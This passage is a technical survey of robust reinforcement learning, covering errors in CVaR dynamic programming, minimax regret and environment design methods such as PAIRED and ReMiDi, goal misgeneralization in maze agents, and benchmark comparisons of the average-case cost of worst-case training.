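In the training environment, AD-RRL scored 3,280 on Hopper, 4,126 on half-cheetah and 4,358 on Walker, compared with 3,347, 3,879 and 3,489 for PolyGRAD, the method it builds on. The differences on Hopper and half-cheetah are within the noise, so the pessimistic training didn't hurt. When Foffano and colleagues changed masses, friction, gravity and motor strength, AD-RRL did better than the other methods, including PolyGRAD and domain randomization, in most tests.

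One of those other methods was M2TD3, which searches for the worst physical parameters. It earned only 362 on Hopper with the physics unchanged, so it apparently hadn't learned the task in the 1.5 million steps allowed. AD-RRL's win over it there is little evidence of which approach is more robust. AD-RRL's performance also fell under some extreme changes. Foffano and colleagues suggest that this is because the generated runs have to remain plausible under the training physics, a limit that CVaR shares.

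### A Bellman equation with a tail level

All of these methods are approximate. For a small problem with known probabilities, one might hope to compute the best policy exactly, by treating the draw of the environment as the first random step of the run. The dynamic programme of Chow and colleagues, which Hau and colleagues examine, was meant to do this. It gives each state a separate value for every tail level α:

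$$V(s,\alpha) = \max_a \min_{\xi} \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \xi(s')\, \bigl[r + \gamma V(s', \alpha\, \xi(s'))\bigr]$$

The adversary chooses the factors ξ, within the same limits as in the dual form of CVaR. For a fixed policy that does not depend on the tail level, this kind of recursion gives the correct CVaR. Many researchers assumed it would still work with a maximum over actions inside it, and used that version in later algorithms and in planning for automated vehicles. Hau and colleagues found a two-state counterexample.

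A run starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability, and α is 0.5. State 2 gives a reward of 10. In state 1 the agent can play safe and get 0, or gamble, losing 50 with probability 0.4 and winning 100 with probability 0.6.

If the agent plays safe, the worst half of runs are those that start in state 1, so the CVaR is 0. If it gambles, the worst half consists of the losses (20% of all runs) and some of the runs that pay 10 (another 30%). The CVaR is then (0.2 × −50 + 0.3 × 10) / 0.5 = −14, so the best achievable CVaR is 0.

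The recursion gives 4. The adversary gives state 1 a probability ζ, which can be anything from 0 to 1. The table shows why the result is 4 by listing the value of each choice for three values of ζ.

| ζ | Gamble | Play safe | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | **−14** | 6 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4 | **4** |
| 1 | 40 | **0** | 40 |

Each bold number is the lowest value the adversary can reach in that column with any ζ. The recursion uses the last column, where the agent picks its action after the adversary has picked ζ. But the adversary is only a device for averaging over the worst half of runs, so there is no ζ for the agent to see before it acts. Which runs are worst depends on what the agent does, so the agent has to choose first, and the right answer is the better of −14 and 0.

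(If the two states stand for two environments and the score is CVaR over environments, the gamble is the better choice, because its average of 40 is above the 10 from state 2. The lowest environment then scores 10, against 0 for playing safe.)

### Why the tail level isn't enough

Overestimating a value does harm when it leads to a policy that isn't the best one, as in another example from Hau and colleagues. The run again starts in either state with equal probability, with α at 0.5. State 2 now gives a reward of 200. In state 1, the agent can take a certain 0, gamble on −100 or 400 with equal probability, or take a third action, which the recursion selects at tail levels above 0.5.

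Gambling is best, with a CVaR of 50, because the worst half of runs then consists of the 25% that lose 100 and another 25% that earn 200. The other two actions have a CVaR of 0. But the recursion never selects gambling, because at every tail level one of the other actions has a higher CVaR within state 1. It calculates a CVaR of 100 for its chosen policy, whose actual CVaR is 0. Hau and colleagues report that such a loss has no upper limit, since it depends on the payoffs of the action that the recursion wrongly selects.

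Godbout and Durand trace the error to a plan that changes with the tail level. The recursion's plan is to play safe in state 1 if the level there is 0.5 or below, and to take the third action if it is higher. Against that plan, the adversary's best move is to leave the probabilities of the two states alone, which keeps the level at 0.5 and gives ½ × 0 + ½ × 200 = 100. The agent therefore plays safe, and the worst half of its runs are the ones through state 1. To represent that half, the adversary would have to double the probability of state 1. But this would raise the level there to 1, where the plan is to take the third action, so the recursion can't account for the true worst half of its own policy's runs.

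They prove that errors of this kind can only make the recursion's value too high, and that the value is correct exactly when some worst-case re-weighting of the runs is consistent with the plan's actions. Developers can therefore treat the value as an optimistic estimate and check the resulting policy by running it.

They also show that no better algorithm could produce a single policy that is optimal for every starting α, which was one of the method's main attractions. In the same example, the best action in state 1 is to play safe if α starts at 0.25, to gamble if it starts at 0.5, and to take the third action if it starts at 0.75. The level on arrival in state 1 is 0.5 in all three cases, so a policy that depends only on the state and the level can't choose the best action in each.

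It can still be right for one starting α. Godbout and Durand give a policy of this kind that gambles at level 0.5, and its value of 50 is correct. Whether such a policy always exists is an open question. They recommend training a separate policy for each α that matters.

### A plan that looks wrong midway

The same example shows that an agent maximizing CVaR can abandon its own best plan partway through a run. Before the run, the best plan is to gamble in state 1, which gives a CVaR of 50, against 0 for playing safe. But suppose the agent recalculates when it reaches state 1, using the CVaR of the remaining rewards at the same α = 0.5. The worst half of the gamble's outcomes are all losses of 100, so the agent plays safe and gets 0, even though the original plan already accounted for reaching state 1. If it does this every time, its CVaR over all runs is 0 instead of 50.

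This is called time inconsistency. At the start, the worst half of runs includes some that go through state 2 and earn 200, so only half of the runs in it lose 100. Once the agent is in state 1, those runs are no longer possible, and every run in the worst half loses 100. Expected return doesn't have this problem, because the action with the best average in state 1 also raises the average over all runs the most.

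Updating the tail level doesn't help here, though it solved the problem in the earlier example of a coin that pays 0 or 100. The correct level in state 1 is still 0.5, and at that level playing safe looks better.

The right choice depends on what the score is for. A company that runs thousands of robots and reports the average of its worst half should stick to the original plan, since some of its robots really are in state 2. A patient who has just had bad news may not care how well things would have gone otherwise. A designer who wants plans that never change can use dynamic risk instead, though it can be far more pessimistic.

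### Keeping track of the reward so far

Hau and colleagues point out that this problem doesn't affect an older approach, which adds the reward earned so far to the state and uses the formula for CVaR as the maximum, over cutoffs $c$, of $c - \frac{1}{\alpha}\mathbb{E}[\max(c - Z, 0)]$.

For any fixed $c$, the best policy has the smallest expected shortfall below $c$. This shortfall is an ordinary average, so ordinary dynamic programming can minimise it, as long as the agent knows how much it has already earned. The planner solves this problem for many values of $c$ and keeps the best result. It can optimise the policy and $c$ in either order because it chooses both to maximise the value. In the failed recursion, the policy maximises the value while the adversary minimises it, so the order of their moves changes the answer.

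In the last example, the best cutoff is $c = 200$. Gambling in state 1 falls short of $c$ by 300 half the time, an average shortfall of 150, while playing safe always falls short by 200. The agent should therefore gamble, and the formula gives 200 − 2 × (½ × 150) = 50, the correct CVaR. The agent reaches the same conclusion when it arrives in state 1 if it still uses its original $c$. It can therefore follow its plan by remembering $c$ and the reward so far.

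Tracking the reward so far takes more computation than tracking the tail level. The tail level always lies between 0 and 1, so a planner can cover it with the same grid in every problem. The reward so far has no fixed range, so its grid may have to be very large when runs are long. A planner that tracks it also has to start again for each new α. Researchers turned to the tail level largely to avoid this extra computation.

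## Should the worst case be counted in return or in regret?

Suppose the tester adds a sixth environment to the table of policies A, B and C, with a body so heavy that the motors can't lift it. Every policy earns 0 there. The three minima, which were 5, 30 and 20, all become 0, so the worst-case score no longer distinguishes the policies. Training better policies won't raise the score while that environment stays in the table.

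An environment that is merely very hard causes a similar problem, because the score then compares policies only on how they do there. This is a standard complaint about Wald's maximin rule. Puppe and Schlag (2006) found that the axioms Milnor used to characterise the rule still lead to maximin if the payoffs possible in different states overlap. But if the payoffs in some states are always lower than in all the others, ignoring those states is also consistent with the axioms. That gives the tester a reason to drop the sixth environment, provided someone has noticed it is hopeless.

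### Measuring the shortfall

Another option is to compare each policy with the best that any policy could do in the same environment. The shortfall is called regret:

$$\mathrm{Regret}(\pi, P) = \max_{\pi'} R(\pi', P) - R(\pi, P)$$

The minimax regret rule, which Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, picks the policy with the smallest maximum regret over the environment set. The regrets below compare each policy with the best of the three in each environment.

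| Policy | Nominal | Light body | Grippy floor | Heavy body | Heavy body, slippery floor | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 25 | 25 |
| B | 50 | 50 | 50 | 25 | 0 | 50 |
| C | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 10 | **20** |

C ranks first by worst-case regret. B has the highest minimum return but ranks last by regret, because it earns only half of what is possible in the three easy environments. Adding the hopeless sixth environment would change nothing, because every agent would have zero regret there.

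The two rules give different guarantees. In any mix of deployments, B averages at least 30, while C averages at most 20 less than using the best of the three policies in each environment. If people get hurt whenever the average drops below 25, B's guarantee is the useful one. Low regret doesn't rule out disasters, because a policy that earns −1,005 where the best possible return is −1,000 has a regret of only 5.

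Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, uses an example from Hodges and Lehmann to show how much the choice between the rules can matter. A forecaster watches some tosses of a coin whose probability of heads, $p$, is unknown, then names a number $q$ between 0 and 1. The fine is $(1-q)^2$ if the next toss is heads and $q^2$ if it is tails, so the expected fine is

$$(q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

A forecaster names a probability $q$ that a coin will land heads, and is fined the squared difference between $q$ and the outcome (1 for heads, 0 for tails). If the true probability is $p$, the expected fine is $(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$. Naming ½ makes this ¼ for every $p$, and no forecast can get below ¼ if the coin is fair. To minimise the largest expected fine, the forecaster therefore has to name ½ even after a thousand heads in a row. Regret removes the unavoidable $p(1-p)$ and leaves $(q-p)^2$. To minimise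 the largest expected regret, the forecaster names the observed share of heads, pulled slightly towards ½. After 100 tosses, the expected regret of this forecast is about 0.002 for every $p$, whereas always naming ½ has a regret of up to 0.25.

Savage considers his own rule, minimax regret, "at best a rule of thumb". Suppose we forecast a coin's probability of heads, $p$, after 100,000 tosses. Using the plain share of heads as the forecast gives about 0.6% more expected regret than the minimax forecast if the coin is exactly fair. It gives less regret when $p$ differs from ½ by at least 0.04, and none if the coin always lands heads. Most people would choose the plain share. Like maximin, minimax regret can do much worse in many cases for a tiny gain in the worst one.

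### A policy that nobody picks

Suppose someone trains a fourth policy, G, which earns 120 in the nominal environment and 0 in the other four. Its largest regret is 100, so the rule won't select it. But G raises the best return in the nominal environment from 100 to 120. This increases C's largest regret from 20 to 40, while A's stays at 25, so the rule now selects A even though neither A nor C has changed. Adding G can't change how the mean or the minimum ranks A and C, because each depends only on a policy's own returns.

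Savage discusses this objection, which he credits to Chernoff. Economists call the principle it violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

One answer is to measure regret against the best achievable return, whether or not anyone has trained a policy that achieves it. If 120 was always possible in the nominal environment, then C's regret there was 40 all along, and G only revealed it. But nobody knows the best achievable return for a complicated robot. Testers have to estimate it from the policies they have, so the ranking can change whenever someone finds a better specialist.

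*Coping Rationally with Ambiguity* (Nehring, 2009) defends this dependence. It argues that a rational chooser who doesn't know the odds should aim for robustness, and that robust choices inherently depend on context and may legitimately violate the usual consistency conditions. Applied to the table, the argument would be that 80 in the nominal environment was close to the best available before G arrived but no longer is. That is a fair point if a usable policy could earn 120, but it is less convincing when the 120 comes from a policy that is useless everywhere else. On a public leaderboard, the dependence would also let a team change the winner by submitting a specialist.

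Regret is also harder to compute than return, because it requires finding the best policy for each environment. Rigter proposes a method that approximates the minimax regret policy for a finite set of candidate decision processes, and corrects an earlier claim that the method was exact under certain assumptions.

### When success is clear-cut

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) describes a situation in which minimax regret has a clear advantage. Suppose every outcome is a success or a failure, and the gap between the worst success and the best failure is larger than the range of rewards within either class. Suppose also that some policy succeeds wherever success is possible. That policy's regret is then always smaller than the gap. A policy that fails where it could have succeeded has a regret at least as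 large as the gap, so minimax regret never selects it.

Two of their examples show that neither the minimum nor the mean has this property. A success earns 75 to 100 and a failure earns −1 to 0.

- **The minimum goes wrong:** one policy earns 0 in both of two environments, and another earns 100 in the first and −1 in the second. The minimum favours the policy that never succeeds, to save one point in an environment where nobody can succeed.
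- **The mean goes wrong:** one policy earns 75 in all five environments. Each of five others earns 100 in four environments and 0 in the fifth, which is a different one for each policy. Whatever the probabilities of the environments, at least one of these five averages 80 or more, so the mean never favours the policy that always succeeds. That policy has a largest regret of 25, against 100 for each of the others.

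### An adversary that builds solvable mazes

Dennis and colleagues use regret to decide which environments an agent should train on. In unsupervised environment design, the developer supplies an environment with free parameters, such as the positions of walls, and an algorithm chooses their values during training. An adversary rewarded for lowering the agent's return learns to build mazes with no path to the goal. Such mazes earn it no reward if it is rewarded for the agent's regret instead.

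To estimate regret, their method, PAIRED, trains a second agent called the antagonist. The agent that the developer wants to improve is the protagonist. Each round works like this:

1. The adversary places the starting point, the goal and up to 50 wall blocks on a 13 × 13 grid.
2. Both agents try the maze several times.
3. The algorithm estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
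4. The adversary and the antagonist learn to increase this difference, and the protagonist learns to reduce it.

An agent gets more reward for reaching the goal sooner, so the adversary gets the most from the easiest maze that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't. As the protagonist improves, the mazes have to get harder. Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist has a minimax regret policy if all three learners reach an equilibrium and the adversary and antagonist together respond as well as possible to the protagonist's policy. Training may not meet these conditions. The estimate can also miss regret, since a solvable maze that neither agent solves gets the same score as an unsolvable one.

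In two difficult mazes designed by people, PAIRED's agents reached the goal in 40% and 18% of trials. Agents trained against a return-minimising adversary reached it in 10% and 0%, and agents trained with domain randomization never did. Each figure comes from only 50 trials, ten for each of five training runs.

Dennis and colleagues also tested a simulated hopper, where the adversary applied extra torques to the joints. Once those torques could match the robot's own, the return-minimising adversary drove the robot's return to zero, where it stayed. PAIRED's adversary kept the task feasible, and the hopper trained against it performed better with new masses and frictions.

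### Why learning can stall

An environment that nobody can solve makes the minimum return useless. Regret has a similar weakness when an agent can't tell which environment it is in. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, illustrate this with two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the agent. The goal is on the left in one and on the right in the other, and the agent earns 1 for the correct turn and −1 for the wrong one. The agent can do no better than toss a coin, which earns 0 on average. An agent that knew where the goal was would earn 1, so the regret is 1 in both mazes, and no policy can lower the larger of the two regrets.

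Suppose the adversary can also choose ordinary mazes, which pay at most 0.9, so the agent's regret in them can't exceed 0.9 even if it never reaches the goal. Once the agent tosses its coin in the T-mazes, the adversary therefore has no reason to choose anything else. The agent has a minimax regret policy but may do very badly in ordinary mazes, and it no longer trains on them. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation.

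Their remedy is to apply the rule repeatedly. After finding a minimax regret policy, the designer removes the environments the adversary was using and fixes the agent's behaviour in every situation that can arise in them. The designer then minimises the largest regret over the remaining environments by changing only what the agent does in other situations, and repeats these steps until no environments are left. In the example, the first round fixes the agent's behaviour in the coin toss, and in the second the agent learns to solve ordinary mazes.

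Beukman and colleagues prove that no round increases either the regret in the environments already removed or the largest regret among those that remain. But they don't guarantee the lowest possible regret in each later round. For example, if an ordinary maze looks like a T-maze at first, the agent must start with the behaviour already fixed for the T-maze.

Their algorithm, ReMiDi, approximates this procedure. They compared it with robust PLR, which generates random environments, keeps those with the highest regret in a buffer and trains the agent only on the buffer. Both methods received exact regrets instead of estimates.

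One test was a game with 64 levers, in which the correct lever gives a reward of 1 and any other gives −1. The adversary can hide which lever is correct, but this multiplies the rewards by ten. Regret is then about 19.7 for guessing, compared with at most 2 when the answer is visible, so robust PLR trained almost entirely on hidden answers. Robust PLR and ReMiDi both found the hidden lever about once in 64 attempts, the best possible rate. When the answer was visible, ReMiDi's agent always pulled the correct lever, while robust PLR's agent still did badly.

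In a second test, simulated robots either had to walk forward despite disturbances or had to guess an arbitrary action they had no way of knowing, with a large reward or penalty depending on the guess. The table shows average returns for walking without disturbances, with standard deviations over ten training runs.

| Training | Ant | Half-cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest return | −49 ± 4 | −16 ± 3 | 86 ± 15 | 148 ± 67 |
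| Highest regret (robust PLR) | −50 ± 2 | −19 ± 14 | 67 ± 19 | 126 ± 68 |
| ReMiDi | **257 ± 35** | **321 ± 16** | **193 ± 2** | **344 ± 21** |

The first two methods trained agents mainly on the guessing task. Beukman and colleagues designed these tests to have regret that no policy can remove, and they acknowledge that stagnation hasn't been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. One reason may be that the usual estimates of regret are too crude to keep the adversary choosing such environments. ReMiDi also requires knowing which observations can occur in each environment. This is easy to work out in a lever game but may be impractical elsewhere.

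### Capable agents with the wrong goal

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) applies regret to a different kind of failure. A mouse trained to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner may learn to go to that corner instead. When the cheese is somewhere else, the mouse still navigates well, but to the wrong place. This is called goal misgeneralization, and the mistaken goal is called a proxy goal.

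The mistake is visible only in some environments. If the cheese is in the corner, the best route to the corner is also the best route to the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call an environment distinguishing if a policy can be optimal for the proxy goal and still fall more than some amount $C$ short of the best return for the true goal. Suppose distinguishing environments make up a share $a$ of training and a larger share $b$ of deployment, and that in all other environments every policy optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal.

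The paper's first theorem concerns training for the mean. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and training stops at some policy whose mean is within ε of the best. If $a$ is no larger than ε, one such policy pursues the proxy goal perfectly in deployment and falls more than $bC$ short on the true goal. This is because a policy that always pursues the proxy goal loses nothing in ordinary environments and at most 1 in each distinguishing one, so its mean in training is at most $a$ below the best. If 1% of training mazes are distinguishing, a mouse that ignores the cheese completely can still be within 0.01 of the best mean. The theorem shows only that training can end this way, not how likely that is.

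The second theorem concerns minimax regret. If a policy's largest regret is within ε of the smallest possible, its average return in deployment is within ε of the best, whatever the mix of environments. The proof depends on the agent seeing which environment it is in, because a single policy can then behave optimally in all of them and have zero regret. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε in every environment, and therefore in every mixture. Conversely, a policy whose average return is within ε of the best in every possible mixture has a largest regret of at most ε.

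If the agent can't see everything, the guarantee weakens by the difference between the lowest worst-case regret that any policy can achieve over the whole set and the lowest average regret that any policy can achieve in deployment. For an agent trained on T-mazes and ordinary mazes but deployed only in ordinary ones, these regrets are 1 and 0. The theorem then guarantees only a return within 1 + ε of the best, which is uninformative when the return in a maze is at most 0.9. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest a refinement like that of Beukman and colleagues for such cases.

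Both theorems also take the true reward as given. If developers forgot to specify what should happen in a rare environment, training on it more often wouldn't produce the right behaviour.

### Three mazes

The experiments use 13 × 13 grids, and the mouse sees the whole maze. The table's last column shows roughly how common distinguishing mazes had to be before domain randomization produced a mouse with the right goal.

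| Grid world | True goal | Proxy goal | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Go to the top-left corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 10% |

In Keys and Chests, opening a chest uses up a key. Most training mazes have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key makes sense. The distinguishing mazes have 10 keys and 3 chests, so a mouse that keeps collecting keys wastes time. In Cheese on a Dish, the researchers gave the dish six channels in the mouse's input and the cheese only one, to make the dish more conspicuous. With one channel each, even domain randomization was fairly robust at low shares, so the 1% figure depends on the dish's extra channels.

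Below these shares, the mice trained with domain randomization still did well in ordinary mazes but pursued the proxy goal in distinguishing ones. More training helped a little. In Cheese on a Dish with a share of 0.1%, domain randomization gradually stopped failing after 200 million steps. At lower shares, it still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most of the regret-based methods did after 200 million.

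Those methods were robust PLR and ACCEL, which also makes small edits to the mazes in its buffer. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried each with two measures of regret. One compares the mouse's current average return with the highest return it has had in that maze, and the other compares it with the true best return, which a separate program calculates. In Cheese in the Corner, every combination of method and measure produced the right goal when 1% of mazes were distinguishing, and some did so at lower shares. ACCEL with the true best return was robust in all three grid worlds at every nonzero share they tried, down to one maze in 100,000.

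The adversaries succeeded by finding the rare mazes where the mouse went wrong and using them much more often. They can't do that if there are no such mazes. When the share of distinguishing mazes was zero, ACCEL worked only when the researchers allowed its edits to create some, for example by moving the cheese.

In Keys and Chests, ACCEL did worse than domain randomization when it used the highest past return to estimate regret. The estimates were poor because chests are scarce in the distinguishing mazes, so a mouse is unlikely to collect many by luck. Suppose it could earn nearly 3 in such a maze, but has never earned more than 1 and currently averages 0.9. Its true regret is about 2, but the estimate is 0.1, so the adversary turns to other mazes. This hurt ACCEL more than robust PLR, apparently because ACCEL's ability to edit mazes gave it more freedom to follow the wrong estimates.

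### The same adversary with return

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that maximising the worst-case return can permit the wrong goal. If walls completely surround the cheese in one maze, every policy has a worst-case return of 0. A mouse that always runs to the corner, or one that never moves, then gets the same score as one that finds the cheese whenever it can be reached. Regret distinguishes them because only the mouse that finds the cheese has zero regret in every solvable maze.

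When the researchers chose mazes by low return instead of high regret, keeping the training methods the same, the mice failed even in ordinary mazes. In Cheese in the Corner, about 80% of the mazes in the buffer were unsolvable at most of the shares tested, compared with about 18% of randomly generated mazes with the cheese in the corner.

In theory, removing the unsolvable mazes would rule out the wrong goal in Cheese in the Corner. No shortest path to the cheese is longer than 128 steps, and with a discount of 0.999 per step, cheese at that distance is still worth about 0.88. The policy with the best minimum would have to earn at least that much in every maze, which means reaching the cheese wherever it is. But this works only because the best possible returns are similar across mazes. If no policy can earn more than 30 with a heavy body on a slippery floor, a policy that earns 30 everywhere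 has the best possible minimum, even if 100 is possible in every other environment.

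## What does training for the worst case cost in average performance?

Training for the worst case can raise a policy's minimum return while lowering its return everywhere else. To measure this effect, Zouitine and colleagues compared five training methods on the *RRLS* benchmark, using Walker, Ant, a hopper, a half-cheetah and a humanoid that has to stand up from the floor.

Three physical parameters vary for each robot; for Walker, they are ground friction, torso mass and thigh mass. For each method and robot, the researchers trained ten policies for five million steps each, using different random seeds. They then ran every policy for five episodes in each environment of a uniform grid, and reported the lowest and the average return. The grid has ten values per parameter, or 1,000 environments, according to *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024), which reuses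 the same baseline scores.

All five methods build on TD3, a standard learning algorithm. "Standard training" is TD3 in the nominal environment alone. The others are domain randomization, the adversarial methods RARL and M2TD3, and NR-MDP, in which an adversary mixes its own action into the robot's at every step. To compare robots whose returns have different scales, Zouitine and colleagues convert each raw score $v$ to

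$$\frac{v - v_{\text{TD3}}}{|v_{\text{M2TD3}} - v_{\text{TD3}}|}.$$

Standard training therefore scores 0, and M2TD3 scores 1 on all five robots because it beats standard training on each. The table shows averages over the robots. Each ± is the standard deviation across training runs, also averaged over the robots.

| Training | Worst case | Average case |
|---|---|---|
| M2TD3 | **1.0 ± 1.01** | 1.0 ± 0.59 |
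| Domain randomization | 0.52 ± 1.16 | **1.68 ± 0.72** |
| RARL | 0.33 ± 0.73 | −0.30 ± 0.71 |
| Standard training | 0 ± 0.60 | 0 ± 0.68 |
| NR-MDP | −0.58 ± 0.45 | −0.58 ± 0.15 |

RARL does better than standard training in the worst case but worse on average. On the half-cheetah, standard training gets an average return of 2,351 and a minimum of −546, while RARL gets an average of 207 and a minimum of −212. But a better minimum can mean little, since a robot that never moved would have a higher minimum than either. The robot earns reward for moving forward and loses it for moving backward, so standing still would return about 0 in every environment. That gives a normalised worst-case score of about 0.21, compared with RARL's 0.13.

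Domain randomization optimises the average, yet it also beats RARL on the worst case. This holds for the half-cheetah, the hopper and Walker, while RARL does better on Ant and the humanoid. (The paper's text lists these robots the other way round, but its table is clear.)

### How much of the ranking is noise?

The humanoid accounts for most of the spread. Domain randomization's normalised worst-case score on it is 0.04, with a standard deviation of 4.1. With only ten runs per robot, this one task makes domain randomization's overall lead of 0.19 over RARL smaller than its standard error of roughly 0.3. Without the humanoid, domain randomization scores 0.64 and RARL 0.30, a gap well above the noise. Domain randomization's average-case lead over M2TD3 is clear even with the humanoid included.

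Raw returns give a better idea of the loss in average performance, because the normalised unit differs between robots. One point of worst-case score equals 2,446 in return on Ant but only 204 on Hopper. This table compares the two best methods.

| Robot | Minimum, domain randomization | Minimum, M2TD3 | Mean, domain randomization | Mean, M2TD3 | Loss of mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 20 | 2,323 | 7,501 | 5,577 | 26% |
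| Half-cheetah | 2,211 | 2,032 | 6,170 | 4,001 | 35% |
| Hopper | 245 | 274 | 1,688 | 1,193 | 29% |
| Humanoid | 64,887 | 71,901 | 110,940 | 109,598 | 1% |
| Walker | 1,318 | 2,214 | 4,611 | 4,311 | 7% |

The loss of mean return is much larger than the noise on the first three robots, but the gain in minimum return is equally clear only on Ant. On Walker the gain is large but uncertain, since the standard deviations are 778 and 1,330. A developer who chose M2TD3 over domain randomization would therefore have given up mean return for a higher minimum on Ant, but on the half-cheetah and hopper would have lost about a third of the mean for no reliable gain.

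"Average" here means the average over the grid, which is very different from performance in the nominal environment. The ant's front left leg has a nominal mass of 0.04, but the grid goes up to 3.0, 75 times as heavy. The hopper's nominal torso mass, 3.53, is outside its test range of 0.1 to 3.0. Standard training is therefore a weak baseline on this grid, which helps explain why M2TD3 beats it on both scores. However, in an earlier set of results, which Zouitine and colleagues reproduce in *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems*, M2TD3 had a lower average than standard training on three of 11 similar tasks.

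### Where over-conservatism comes from

A policy is over-conservative if it gives up return in likely conditions to guard against conditions that are very unlikely or impossible. The max-min objective encourages this because only improvement in the worst environment raises the score. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (Dong, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a helicopter controller. If the adversary can set the physical parameters to impossible values, the controller has to fly worse in real conditions to fly better in impossible ones. An Ant with one leg 75 times too heavy may be another example of an impossible condition.

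Training against an adversary that can switch the dynamics freely during a run also lowers average performance. *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* addresses this by limiting how far the parameters can move per step. In training, the limit is 0.001 for a parameter range of length 1, so a parameter needs a whole run of 1,000 steps to cross its range.

With this limit, RARL's worst-case score rises from 0.33 to 0.92 and its average from −0.30 to 1.53. M2TD3's worst case hardly changes (1.0 to 1.02), but its average rises from 1.0 to 2.91. The explanation fits the RARL result well, but it accounts less easily for the M2TD3 result, because M2TD3 already keeps the parameters fixed during a run. Perhaps M2TD3's average rises because a drifting adversary exposes the agent to more environments. On Ant, however, the limited version of M2TD3 has a worst-case score of −0.06, so it loses everything M2TD3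 had gained there.

A similar effect appears when the agent is averse to bad luck. Moghimi and Ku (2025), in *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures for Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on a simulated trading task with α = 0.2. An agent trained on the CVaR of its total return had a higher mean return than one that reapplied CVaR at every step, and about the same CVaR. The two agents used different learning algorithms, but the step-by-step version was again more conservative in a second comparison that changed only how the risk measure was applied.

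These results suggest that much of the measured loss in average performance comes from the training methods. Some loss is unavoidable when a single policy can't tell apart environments that require different behaviour. Yet when Zouitine and colleagues gave M2TD3's agent the physical parameters, its average rose only to 1.40, still below domain randomization's average without them.

*Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* supports the same conclusion. Its method, IWOCS, trains an ordinary policy in one environment, searches for the environment where that policy does worst, trains another policy there, and repeats. In each state, the robot then follows whichever stored policy has the lowest predicted return, or a domain-randomized policy if the state is unfamiliar. On the 11 tasks, the version that uses grid search scored 2.04 on the worst case and 3.13 on the average, against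 0.70 and 1.21 for domain randomization. Two hopper tasks inflate the worst-case score, which would be about 1.2 without them, and IWOCS did worse than M2TD3 on Ant. Still, IWOCS improved both scores, so a robust policy can achieve a higher average than domain randomization does.

### Why the half-cheetah doesn't need pessimism

The *RRLS* paper suggests that the half-cheetah is naturally well balanced, even when its mass or friction changes, so a cautious estimate of future reward adds little. That would explain why domain randomization matches M2TD3's minimum there. The robot still needs to train in varied conditions, since standard training has a minimum of −546, but the bad conditions apparently don't need extra weight.

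*Bootstrapping Expectiles in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) offers some indirect support. It trains robots in the nominal environment with a critic whose pessimism the developer can adjust. The best setting raised Ant's return from 1,900 with a single neutral critic to 4,460, but raised the half-cheetah's only from 10,360 to 10,420. The evidence is mixed because TD3's usual pair of critics, which is also pessimistic, did better on the half-cheetah, reaching 10,910.

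The price of robustness should also be low when the same behaviour helps everywhere. If a wider stance stops Walker from falling on slippery floors and costs it little speed on the others, the minimum and the mean rise together. If a heavy body needs a slow shuffle and a light one could run, they conflict. A developer can't easily tell in advance which of these applies, but can train one policy for each objective and compare them. (The newer *RobustRLlib* (2026) includes both RARL and domain randomization, which makes such comparisons easier.)

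### Weighting environments by rank

Developers who want something between the mean and the minimum can give every environment some weight, with more for those where the policy does badly. You, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *User-Oriented Robust Reinforcement Learning*, rank the environments from worst to best for the current policy, so that $x$ runs from 0 to 1, and weight each one by

$$W(x) = (k+1)(1-x)^k.$$

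At $k = 0$ all environments count equally, which gives the mean. At $k = 1$ the worst half gets 75% of the weight. At $k = 21$ the worst tenth gets about 90%, and as $k$ grows the score approaches the minimum. Unlike CVaR, this score always gives the better environments some weight.

For the five equally likely environments in the invented table, A is best when $k$ is below about 0.5, C when $k$ is between about 0.5 and 4.7, and B when $k$ is higher. The formula doesn't determine the right value of $k$, so the user still has to choose it.

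The user also needs to know how likely each environment is, or be able to sample environments as they occur in use. The first version of the method divides the parameter range into small blocks, runs the policy at one point in each, sorts the results and updates the policy on the weighted score. You et al. prove that this version gets within $\varepsilon$ of the best score if the policy update works well enough and the dynamics, rewards and policy vary smoothly. Small errors in the probabilities do little harm. But the number of blocks grows as $1/\varepsilon^d$ for $d$ parameters, so halving the error with three parameters takes eight times as many blocks. The second version needs no probabilities and averages groups of runs instead. The bound on its work grows as $1/\varepsilon^{2d+4}$, so halving the error with three parameters takes about a thousand times as much work.

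You et al. tested both versions on six simulated robots, with six training runs each and 100 test environments. The baselines included EPOpt, which trains on the worst runs, and two kinds of domain randomization. At $k = 1$, the version with known probabilities had a higher mean score than every baseline on all six robots, though on Walker it scored 1,373 against 1,368, with standard deviations above 500. On the worst 10% of runs, it scored higher than the baselines on five robots, again with much overlap.

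Something besides the weighting probably contributed to these leads. At $k = 0$ the method optimises the plain mean, as domain randomization does, yet it scored 3,393 on Ant against 2,475 for the better kind of domain randomization. Covering the parameter range systematically may explain part of this gap. The tests also used much narrower ranges than *RRLS*, with density within 25% of its middle value for most robots. They therefore don't show how the method would handle Ant's very heavy leg.

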